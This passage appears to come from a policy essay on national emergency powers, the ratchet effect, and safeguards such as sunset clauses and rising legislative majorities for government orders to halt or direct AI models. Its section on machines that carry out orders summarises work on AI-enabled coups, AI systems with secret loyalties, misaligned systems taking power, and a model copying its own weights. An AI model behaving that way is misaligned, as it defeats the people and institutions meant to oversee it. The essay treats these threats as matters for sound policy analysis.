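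V-Dem, a Swedish research institute where Lührmann has worked, examined the same year and reported in 2021 that most democracies had acted responsibly, though 9 had committed major violations of international standards for emergency measures and 23 moderate ones. Violations were more common in autocracies. V-Dem researchers led by Amanda Edgell also studied 144 countries from March to December 2020 and found no sign that governments breaking more of these standards had fewer Covid-19 deaths. The comparison is rough because official death counts are least reliable where the press is least free, but it is still evidence against Posner and Vermeule's view that a government has to give up liberty to become safer.

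### The American count

Presidents have declared at least 92 national emergencies since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 up to June 24, 2026. Trump declared another on August 26 over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had also declared an emergency over grid security in 2020, which the Biden administration suspended and then apparently let lapse.

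About 48 of the 91 emergencies were still in force in June, which matches the count in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Half of those still in force were more than ten years old. The typical emergency that had formally ended lasted between four and five years. The status of a few is unclear because nobody renewed or ended them.

| Emergency | Declared | What happened to it |
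|---|---|---|
| Iran | November 1979 | Still in force |
| September 11 attacks | September 2001 | Still in force |
| Export controls | August 2001 | Still in force |
| Hurricane Katrina (wage rules) | September 2005 | President revoked it after 8 weeks |
| H1N1 influenza | October 2009 | Apparently lapsed |
| Southern border | February 2019 | New president ended it in 2021, and Trump restored it in 2025 |
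| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 |

Most of the long-lived emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and few Americans notice them. The September 11 emergency is different because it lets presidents call up military reservists, among other things. Trump's renewal in September 2026 was the 25th in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

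The export emergency bears directly on AI. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared emergencies six times to keep export controls in force because the law authorizing them kept expiring. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent export law, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic, but the 2001 emergency is still in effect.

The Brennan Center counts 137 powers that a president can unlock by declaring an emergency, and 13 more that require Congress to declare it. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 of the president's powers that require only the declaration. For example, Trump used his energy emergency to waive the limits on a president's power to direct investment in American industry under the Defense Production Act. The only condition for that waiver is that a national emergency exists, so Diamond doubts that a judge would have any legal standard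 to apply.

Although presidents have many emergency powers, Goitein finds "surprisingly little abuse" of them before 2019. Apart from emergencies declared to impose sanctions, presidents had declared only five, all after sudden events. Trump then used one to pay for his border wall. In 2022 Biden tried to use the pandemic emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's 11 in four years.

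Diamond counted presidential orders that mention an emergency and do not rest on the sanctions law. At the pace of his first year back in office, Trump would issue six and a half times as many such orders this term as presidents have averaged per term this century. Counting orders by a word in the text is crude, and Diamond works for a group that campaigns on environmental law, but Goitein's count of declarations supports the same conclusion. Law and procedure changed little in 2019, so the earlier restraint seems to have depended on the presidents themselves.

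In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney warned that Trump's emergency declaration over the border wall put the United States in the company of eroding democracies, though they thought American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

### Four emergencies

**Weimar Germany.** Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president suspend certain basic rights and use the army when public order was seriously disturbed. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, could cancel his measures by a simple majority. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times, partly to put down armed uprisings, and the republic survived. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected a budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg imposed it under Article 48. When the Reichstag cancelled the decree, he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new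 decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed 5 laws while the president issued more than 60 emergency decrees. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hitler's government used the same article to suspend civil liberties. Historians disagree about how much of the blame Article 48 deserves, because by 1930 the parties could no longer agree on a government, and Hitler also needed an army and a movement. But the article made it easier for the parties not to agree, and the Reichstag's power to cancel decrees failed as a safeguard because the president could dissolve the Reichstag.

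French President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, while gunmen were still holding hostages in the Bataclan concert hall. The attackers killed 130 people. Under a 1955 law, the emergency let officials search homes without a judge's warrant and put people under house arrest. Police searched about 4,300 places in the first year, and a parliamentary report found that around 20 of those searches had led to investigations of terrorist conspiracy. Officials also confined at least 24 climate activists to their home areas during the Paris climate summit. On July 14, 2016, Hollande said that he would let the emergency end that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency instead. It ended on November 1, 2017, two days after a new law had put milder versions of several of its powers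 into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's approval to search a home, which was an improvement. The new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in July 2021.

Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. It kept an expiry date on Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. By 2006, a court that oversees surveillance had secretly accepted that nearly every American's phone records were relevant. Most members of Congress who voted to renew the section probably did not understand this, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which collecting these records in bulk had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism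 investigation. An appeals court held in May 2015 that the law had never allowed bulk collection. The section lapsed that June, and Congress revived it a day later without bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on a renewal, and Congress has not restored it. The expiry date did eventually end the power, but only after more than 18 years.

**The bank holiday of 1933.** When Roosevelt closed the banks on March 6, Americans were withdrawing cash and gold faster than the banks could supply them. Examiners identified the sound banks, which began to reopen a week later, and by the end of the month people had put back about two-thirds of the money they had been hoarding. The closure worked, but in April Roosevelt used the same wartime law to make Americans hand in most of their gold. The emergency he had declared was still in effect forty years later,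 when a Senate committee found it along with one declared by Truman and two by Nixon, as Becky Little recounts. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act.

### The stomp reflex

In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp described a "stomp reflex", a tendency for governments in a crisis to seize more control than the danger calls for. Leaders often justify this by saying that the public will panic, but panic is much rarer than they expect, so the extra control solves a problem that hardly exists. Some of it may also remain after the crisis. Kemp thinks officials are often the ones who panic. He and Carla Zoe Cremer wanted the public to have a say in which existential risks to run, and he applies the stomp reflex to global catastrophes, where the danger is greatest and officials can demand the most control.

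Sociologists have studied fires, floods and bombings since the 1950s, and they usually find that people help one another and leave in a fairly orderly way. In 2008 Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used "elite panic" to mean both that officials fear the public will panic and that officials panic themselves. New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is the standard example. On August 31, 2005, with people still trapped on rooftops, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing people and go after looters. Officials repeated stories, most of them false, of mass murder at the Superdome, a stadium full of evacuees. On September 4 police shot six unarmed people near the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

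The June 2026 order was partly similar, since officials acted within a day on an alarming account that nobody had independently checked. But the federal government was also too slow to respond to Katrina, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water as a result. An official who had broken a few rules to send buses would have been right. So far, officials have more often underreacted to AI, as Johnson did when he said the companies could regulate themselves.

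Kemp's examples are also unrepresentative. Of the 853 declarations in the database, 738 showed no breach of the constitution. Many were probably dull, like Obama's 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza, which mainly let hospitals set aside some federal rules, for example to treat patients in tents. A lawful declaration can still do harm, as Hindenburg's budget decree shows. But the stomp reflex is better understood as a risk that rises with fear and weak oversight than as something governments always do. Consistent with this, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) insist on separating emergencies over natural disasters from other kinds in a later book chapter, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*

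### How far this applies to AI

In most of these cases the government used its powers against ordinary people. French police searched homes, and Erdoğan dismissed teachers and judges. An AI shutdown would fall mainly on a handful of companies, which can afford good lawyers. Taking a model offline does not put anyone in prison or close a newspaper, so the 59% figure probably overstates the danger from a narrow shutdown power.

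Having few targets also has a drawback, because a government can pressure five companies by phone, whereas intimidating a million people takes many visible actions. These companies want government contracts, export licences and data centre permits, so they may give in without a formal order, as OpenAI did when it limited a release at the government's request in June. V-Dem's ratings would not reflect that. Hundreds of millions of people also get information from these companies' chatbots, so an official who can suspend a model has some influence over what it tells people about him.

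AI also resembles a security crisis more than a pandemic. During the pandemic, journalists could count deaths and compare countries, which made it easier for courts and legislatures to question lockdowns. With AI, much of the evidence may be secret. Ginsburg and Versteeg think the gloomier theories of emergency rule come from national security crises and may not suit pandemics. By the same reasoning, their reassuring results may not suit AI. The secret interpretation of Section 215 is probably a closer precedent than New Zealand's lockdown.

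The largest difference is that a pandemic or a banking panic ends. If 2% of democracies erode in an ordinary year, as before, and emergencies cause all of the 59% increase, one year of emergency raises the risk of erosion from 2% to about 3.2%. Ten years of emergency raise it from about 18% to about 28%. The true increase is probably smaller because of selection, and nobody knows whether it would stay the same each year. But the added risk after a decade is about eight times the added risk after one year, so *A* depends heavily on how long the emergency lasts. An order against one misbehaving model could end within weeks, like the closure of the banks. An emergency over AI in general would more likely last over ten years, as half of current American emergencies have.

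One of those already involves AI. In April 2015 President Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with such attacks. The Commerce Department drafted a rule but never finished it. The emergency is now in its twelfth year, so a president who wanted to restrict foreigners' use of American computers for AI could start from it instead of declaring a new one.

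## How temporary authority becomes permanent, and who holds power without it

Governments usually give up some of the power they gain in a crisis, but seldom all of it. The economic historian Robert Higgs called this the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In an article for Econlib, he writes that a war or depression makes people want action, and the government expands quickly. When the crisis ends, officials drop many of the new measures, but others survive in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings. By then many former opponents have got used to a more active government, so the next crisis starts from a higher level of government power.

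The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, has outlasted the Korean War, the emergency it was passed for. By the middle of 1953, as the war was ending, Congress had let the act's wage and price controls and a power to seize property expire. It kept the power to put defence orders first and has renewed it more than 50 times. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that presidents have since used the act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defence.

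Economists dispute how far the ratchet explains the growth of government. In Higgs's own figures, American government spending rose from 7.5% of national output in 1913 to 27% in 1960, after two world wars and the Depression. Sweden stayed out of both wars, yet its spending rose from 10.4% in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996, the highest in his table. In a 2014 Econlib discussion, one reader argued that most crises cause only a temporary jump in spending, and that the Depression was the exception.

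This dispute matters less for AI, because a power to shut down a model costs almost nothing to keep. If the power outlasted its purpose, the evidence would be in the laws still in force rather than in government spending.

### Why a power outlives its reason

Emergency programmes create jobs and contracts. Suppose a scheme to monitor AI developers costs $2 billion a year. Each American pays about $6, which is too little to complain about, but ten contractors receive $200 million each and will lobby hard for renewal. Nine years after the September 11 attacks, the Washington Post counted 1,931 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar interest in keeping the law that requires developers to hire them.

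Secrecy then makes it hard to find out whether the programme works. Americans could not debate the bulk collection of their phone records until Snowden revealed it. AI could make this worse. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box", in which an AI system that nobody fully understands sits inside a classified programme. A senator with the right clearance might learn that a model had flagged a developer as dangerous but be unable to find out why.

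Courts and officials also build on what earlier governments did. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling would remain "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. Precedent can also limit power, as it did in the steel seizure and tariff cases, but only after a court rules. No court ruled on the June 2026 order, so the next commerce secretary can point out that it worked.

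The official who declares an emergency often decides when it is over. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983, and two years later Congress amended the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

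Even a president who doesn't want to keep emergency powers has a reason to renew them. If he ends an AI emergency and a model attacks a power grid the next week, voters will blame him. If he renews it needlessly, he will burden developers and their users, but few voters will notice. Hollande faced the same choice over France's state of emergency after the attack in Nice.

### Machines that carry out orders

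Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will remove the practical limits on presidential power. Presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch, he writes, because nobody can supervise nearly 3 million employees. Officials misread instructions, delay them or quietly resist. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

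A president could change this by training a model on his speeches, orders and posts, then using it to check every agency memo against his preferences. He could have an "opinion" on rules for organic food labels without ever having thought about them. Rozenshtein cites an early sign of this: Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign.

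He also describes an emergency in which a foreign power uses AI to attack American infrastructure, and within hours the president invokes several emergency laws. AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and is ready for use in the next crisis. Eventually the president's own AI systems might assess whether a threat exists.

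A president who wants a model to read employees' emails for signs of disloyalty needs one that will not refuse. An emergency power over developers could help the president get one if it let officials decide what a model will do. The government can already run an open model such as Llama without its maker's permission, but for the most capable closed models it needs the company's cooperation or a way to compel it.

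Rozenshtein calls his argument forward-looking but "not speculative", because current law and technology already allow most of it. That seems fair for monitoring, but the idea of one model applying the president's views everywhere is more speculative. By April 2026 federal agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were running or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 as high-impact, meaning they could affect a decision with legal or other serious consequences for someone. These are separate projects in separate agencies, far from a single model.

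His history is also too kind to earlier governments, which had permanent emergencies well before AI. He says that emergencies used to be rare and temporary and that AI ends this, but he also counts more than 40 that were still running in 2025.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the more extreme possibility that a few people could use AI to seize power illegally. People who attempt this have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. When hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials, a few people might not need anyone else's consent.

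Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. AI systems may be loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They may have secret loyalties built into them during training. Or a small group may have exclusive access to AI abilities that would help it seize power, such as planning or cyberattacks.

Officials with emergency power to order changes to a model could make it obey the president personally or give it a hidden loyalty. Those with power only to halt models could still create exclusive access by shutting down every leading developer except one.

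This argument depends on AI that nobody has yet shown to exist. Soldiers are still human, and models that write excellent code cannot physically seize a television station. A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems completely. One reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that misaligned systems could then very easily take power for themselves, since the plotter could not easily use people to control them. That risk might deter a careful plotter but would do little to stop a reckless one.

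The weaker version of the worry doesn't involve a coup. A Lawfare article points out that people who carry out a president's orders have their own interests and sometimes resist, and that the American system has always relied partly on this. When a government replaces officials with software, fewer people are left who could refuse an unlawful order.

### Power without a vote

People who want public authority over AI have a strong answer to all this. If the government cannot stop a model, the decision stays with a few companies rather than passing to voters or Congress. A handful of executives at those companies decide which models to build, what the models will refuse to do and who may use the most dangerous ones.

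Both sides have a point in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Many Americans would probably be glad that Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance. But nobody elected its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a later one could drop the restriction without asking anyone. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said that soldiers would sleep better knowing that "no private company" would insert its opinions into the chain of command. Voters who distrust the president may prefer the company, but they have no say in how long its policy lasts.

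Delay can also entrench the companies. Each generation of models helps pay for the next and for lobbyists, while hospitals and banks come to depend on their products. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with a few large companies wanting the technology to continue.

A lead in AI may also become harder to close. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI ability, measured by time horizon, doubles every four months, its best model is about 1.7 times as capable as theirs. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 8 times as capable. Rivals might still catch up by copying its methods, and nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. But such a lead is one way a company could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI, and Davidson and his co-authors worry about the heads of AI companies as well as presidents and generals.

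In November 2026 Governor Newsom presented a plan that would give California, rather than the developer, the final decision on shutting down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, according to Al Bayan (2026), a newspaper in Dubai. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not do so. A shutdown order would stay in force while the company appealed. The state could also limit the computing power that companies use for automated AI research if that research posed a catastrophic risk. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law. The state acknowledges in its report that a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

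The private-power reply is a good argument for public authority but a weaker one for emergency authority. If the problem is that nobody elected the companies, the obvious remedy is a statute debated in Congress, since an order from one official does little to bring the public into the decision. The reply supports emergency powers mainly when Congress will not act and the companies' power is growing quickly. Even then, emergency powers can increase private power, because a president who halts every developer but one strengthens that company as well as himself.

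### From stopping a model to using it

Ordering a company to stop a model does not give the government the legal right to use it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that shut down a model on the government's orders would have to preserve its weights and operating data, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. This is sensible, since investigators may need the weights and the company may later restart the model. But an intact copy would then exist if an official later found another law under which to demand it.

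In practice, though, officials can use the threat of stopping a model to influence what it does. The best evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped its threat to compel the company and excluded it instead. Judge Lin's August ruling did not cover a separate designation Hegseth had made under a 2018 federal purchasing law. An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one on September 25, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

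The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The judges found it reasonable to worry that a defence system built on Claude might not work when needed. An army does need to know whether its systems will work, and a buyer can normally choose another supplier.

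Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon stopped using Claude and made contractors stop using it in defence work, but it did not shut the model down. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had plenty of other customers. A shutdown order would cut off all of them, so the threat of one would be much harder to resist.

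### Inspect, halt, direct, take over

An emergency power over AI can let the government inspect a model, halt it, direct what it does or take it over. Some bills combine several of these powers. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the department that inspected models could also order dangerous ones disconnected, modified or disabled, and people who broke the law could forfeit intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The table ranks the four powers by the danger of entrenchment, from lowest to highest.

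| Power | Example | What the holder gains | Why it might outlast its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Biden's 2023 reporting duties | Knowledge of what models can do | Few people notice it |
| Halt | AI Kill Switch Act | A threat to use against companies | Officials may want to keep the threat |
| Direct | Hegseth's demand that Anthropic drop its limits | A model that does what the holder wants | Users may not see what has changed |
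| Take over | Seizing a model's weights | A model its developer cannot withhold | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

Inspection is the power most likely to become permanent, but it would also do the least harm if it did. The danger from AI is lasting, so regular inspection makes sense as an ordinary duty. But it matters who inspects, because an intelligence agency that tests a model's hacking abilities may learn of software flaws it would rather exploit than report.

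The power to halt an AI model is more dangerous as a threat than in use, because an actual order tends to create pressure to lift it. Users notice at once, the developer loses money every day, and the official gains no new ability from a model that is switched off. Legion LegalTech sued within two weeks of the June order. An unspoken threat creates no such pressure, so it can last for years.

A power to direct gives its holder something useful that he will want to keep. A chatbot that gave gentler answers about the president would still work, and most users would never know that an official had asked for the change. Rozenshtein wrote during the February dispute that the legality of using the Defense Production Act depends on what the government demands. Making Anthropic supply the same model without its contractual limits is closer to an ordinary defence order than making it retrain the model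 to stop refusing requests. Retraining is also more dangerous, because the changed model could outlast the emergency.

Korean War history seems to contradict seizure's last place in the ranking, since Congress let the power to seize property expire in 1953 but kept the power to direct orders. Seizure is visible to everyone, and owners fight it hard. Truman gave the steel mills back as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him. But a government that returned model weights could keep a copy, and the developer would have no sure way to find out. Seizing weights is therefore irreversible, as some AI disasters are according to P3.

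A government can quickly give up something it has taken over when it has little reason to keep it. When an American bank fails, federal officials often close it on a Friday and sell it to another bank by Monday. A president who had seized the most capable AI model in the world would have many reasons to keep it.

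## Rules that try to combine speed with accountability

A law can let an official halt an AI model immediately but require an explanation to keep it halted a year later. Lawyers have long tried to write laws like this, mostly to deal with wars, epidemics and terrorism.

### Triggers written in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a version for AI companies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to take a specific precaution if its tests show that a model has a certain ability. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when this ability will arrive can still agree on the promise, because developers have to do little to keep it until then.

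These commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold in its own policy. But a company can rewrite its own promises. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies could not change a statutory trigger on their own. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, wants a clear-cut threshold for government action on AI.

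A clear-cut threshold can also be met too late, or not at all, in a real emergency. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to poor countries when an epidemic met certain published conditions. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing for it, because the conditions required 20 deaths in a second country. They paid for Covid-19, but that outbreak did not meet the conditions until almost three weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic.

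An AI law could list specific warning signs that justify an emergency order and add a general clause for unlisted dangers. The general clause would be easier to abuse, so orders under it should expire sooner. For example, an order might last 30 days if a model had copied its own weights, but only five if the official relied on the general clause.

### Separating the declaration from the order

In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint someone else as dictator to deal with a crisis, and the dictator had to step down within six months. Ancient writers record dozens of dictators who gave up the office over about three centuries, until Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC. The early records are unreliable, but the principle is sound, because someone who gains no power from an emergency has less reason to invent one.

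In the 2022 testimony *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, Canaparo, a lawyer then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Congress should usually declare national emergencies itself. That would take too long if an AI model were already escaping. Instead, the secretary could give an order once a standing technical panel had certified that a warning sign had occurred.

In the earlier false-alarm example, a warning fired in 90% of dangerous months and 5% of safe ones, giving 90 real warnings and 495 false ones. Suppose an order needed the approval of both the panel and the secretary, and each judged independently with that same accuracy. Both would approve an order in 81% of dangerous months and 0.25% of safe ones, producing 81 justified orders and about 25 unjustified ones. Requiring both approvals would remove nearly all the false alarms but also nine justified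 orders, and for anyone who accepts P3, those nine could matter more than everything else.

The secretary could therefore start an order alone but would need the panel's agreement within, say, three days to continue it. The panel would also need its own evidence, because its agreement would add little if it relied on the same phone call from a company as the secretary did.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

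Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) after the September 11 attacks. He feared that each new attack would produce another round of permanent restrictions, so he proposed temporary emergency powers that become harder to renew. The executive could act alone for about a week while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, the first two-month extension would need a 60% vote, the second 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency.

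Suppose a president ordered a model offline for six months on March 1, 2027, and both chambers of Congress had to approve each extension.

| Date | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | None, for one week | 0 | 0 |
| March 8 | More than half | 218 | 51 |
| May 8 | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| July 8 | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| September 8, if the order continued | 80% | 348 | 80 |

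The order would need three votes to last until September 1. Trump would need Democratic support for all three, because Republicans will hold at most 176 House seats and 44 Senate seats. The rising majorities matter more when the president's party controls Congress. If that party held 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as Democrats will, it could win the March vote alone. It would need two representatives and four senators from the other party in May, and 46 representatives and 14 senators in July. A president who had shut down a model to help a friendly company would probably lose a vote by July.

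A president with good reasons might lose too, since 31 senators could end an order in July even if the model were still dangerous. Ackerman's scheme assumes that ordinary law should be handling the problem by then. Congress would have had four months to pass one, about as long as it took to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Congress also cannot firmly bind itself to such a scheme by statute. A later Congress could extend the order with an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority in the House and, usually, 60 votes in the Senate. Ackerman's higher thresholds would be only a strong expectation unless the Constitution included them.

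Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a majority the first time and by 60% after that. During Covid-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 law, and a minister extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament.

### Expiry dates and the 1983 ruling

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya on a student visa and stayed after it expired. In 1974 an immigration judge let him remain. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House did so without a vote in the Senate or the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and the president has the chance to veto it.

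The ruling that let Chadha stay in the country also ended Congress's power to stop an emergency without the president's agreement. The Brennan Center considers the National Emergencies Act's other two safeguards useless as well. Declarations lapse after a year, but the president can renew them with a signature. Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but this requirement has not restrained presidents.

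A sunset clause avoids the problem in *Chadha* because the power ends on a set date without a vote. At present, opponents of an emergency need 290 representatives and 67 senators to end it over a veto. If emergencies expired unless Congress approved them, the president would need 218 representatives and 51 senators to keep one. Getting a vote might also take 60 senators, which is why the Niskanen Center's *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* combines automatic expiry with fast-track votes on extension.

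Support for limiting emergency powers crosses political lines. The Cato Institute proposed that declarations lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress vote on every yearly renewal. According to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*, several bills in 2022 would have set the limit at 30 days, and Bernie Sanders was among the senators who wanted to curb these powers. Congress did not pass the bills. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", in a chapter summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). They propose short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

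Legislatures can also renew powers out of habit. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, Britain enacted a Prevention of Terrorism Act with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. In September 2020 the House of Commons debated the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers for 90 minutes and voted 330 to 24 to keep them. Most of those powers expired in March 2022 because the act set a two-year limit.

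An AI law should probably set separate expiration dates for each emergency order and for the power to issue one. A 30-day limit on each order prevents a company from staying shut down because officials neglected to lift the order, but the secretary could still threaten other companies for decades. If the power itself expired after, say, five years, Congress would have to consider how officials had used it, including any orders they threatened but never issued.

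### State emergency laws after Covid-19

Frazier argues that state emergency laws are too broad for AI. Texas law, for example, defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of severe damage from "any natural or man-made cause", and explicitly includes cybersecurity events. After declaring a disaster, the governor can take over private property, with compensation, if he finds it necessary. A governor who thought an AI model was dangerous could plausibly take over the data centre it ran in. His declaration would last 30 days, but he could renew it himself, as Governor Greg Abbott did every month for Covid-19 until June 2023.

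Frazier wants an objective trigger, so that a governor would have to point to something others could check, not just a general fear of AI. He also draws on what states did after the pandemic. In 2021, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit governors' emergency powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Meryl Chertoff, a state government expert at Georgetown, told Reason that the underlying problem was an acute issue becoming a chronic one.

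- **Michigan.** The state's supreme court ruled in October 2020 that Governor Gretchen Whitmer's continuing emergency was illegal. Days later her health department issued new mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different law. Legislators repealed the 1945 act she had relied on in 2021, using a citizens' petition that she could not veto. She vetoed eight further bills in 2022.
- **Pennsylvania.** Legislators voted to end the Covid-19 emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution, much as in *Chadha*. In May 2021 voters changed the constitution. Emergencies now end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and it can end one without the governor.
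- **Kentucky.** In 2021 the legislature overrode a veto to limit many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days without its approval.
- **Ohio.** Legislators also overrode a veto in 2021. Emergencies there lapse after 90 days unless the legislature extends them, and it can vote to end them earlier.

Pennsylvania's governor had renewed an emergency over opioid addiction every 90 days since January 2018. Under the state's 21-day limit, it lapsed in August 2021 when the legislature declined to extend it. Many people were still dying of overdoses, but by then the problem clearly belonged under ordinary law. The limit also leaves time to respond to a real emergency. When a section of highway collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, the state had traffic moving again in 12 days. Kentucky's legislature sits for only part of the year, so the governor had to call a special session in September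 2021. Legislators took three days to extend the state's Covid emergency until January and cancel his mask rule for schools.

These limits leave a governor free to act on the first day. Some states instead took powers away altogether, as North Dakota did when it barred state officials from ordering people to wear masks. The AI equivalent would be forbidding shutdowns because the June order was bad.

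Michigan offers the more useful warning. In *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026), the Mackinac Center, whose lawyers helped bring the case against Whitmer, counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. It compares her with Trump, who turned to other tariff laws after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Even excellent safeguards in a new AI law would achieve little if a president could still use export law for the same purpose. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by making its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risk.

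States could also adopt model laws drafted by outside experts. The best known is the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), which law professor Lawrence Gostin and colleagues wrote for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Lagay 2004, *The Proposed Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*). Under it, an emergency declaration ends after 30 days unless the governor renews it, and legislators can end it by majority vote in both chambers. If the legislature does nothing, the governor can keep renewing the declaration. By contrast, the *Emergency Power Limitation Act* from ALEC, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, makes statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights expire after a short period unless the legislature ratifies them. ALEC's act may not cover an order against an AI company, because courts have not settled whether an AI model's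 answers count as protected speech.

### Judges, reasons and compensation

An emergency law can involve judges quickly by requiring the government, rather than the company, to go to court. In an emergency, the US attorney general can start wiretapping a suspected spy without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days and stop the wiretap if the court refuses. An emergency AI order could work the same way, taking effect at once but lapsing after a week unless a judge approves it. Londono also wants the government to argue for shutdowns before a judge.

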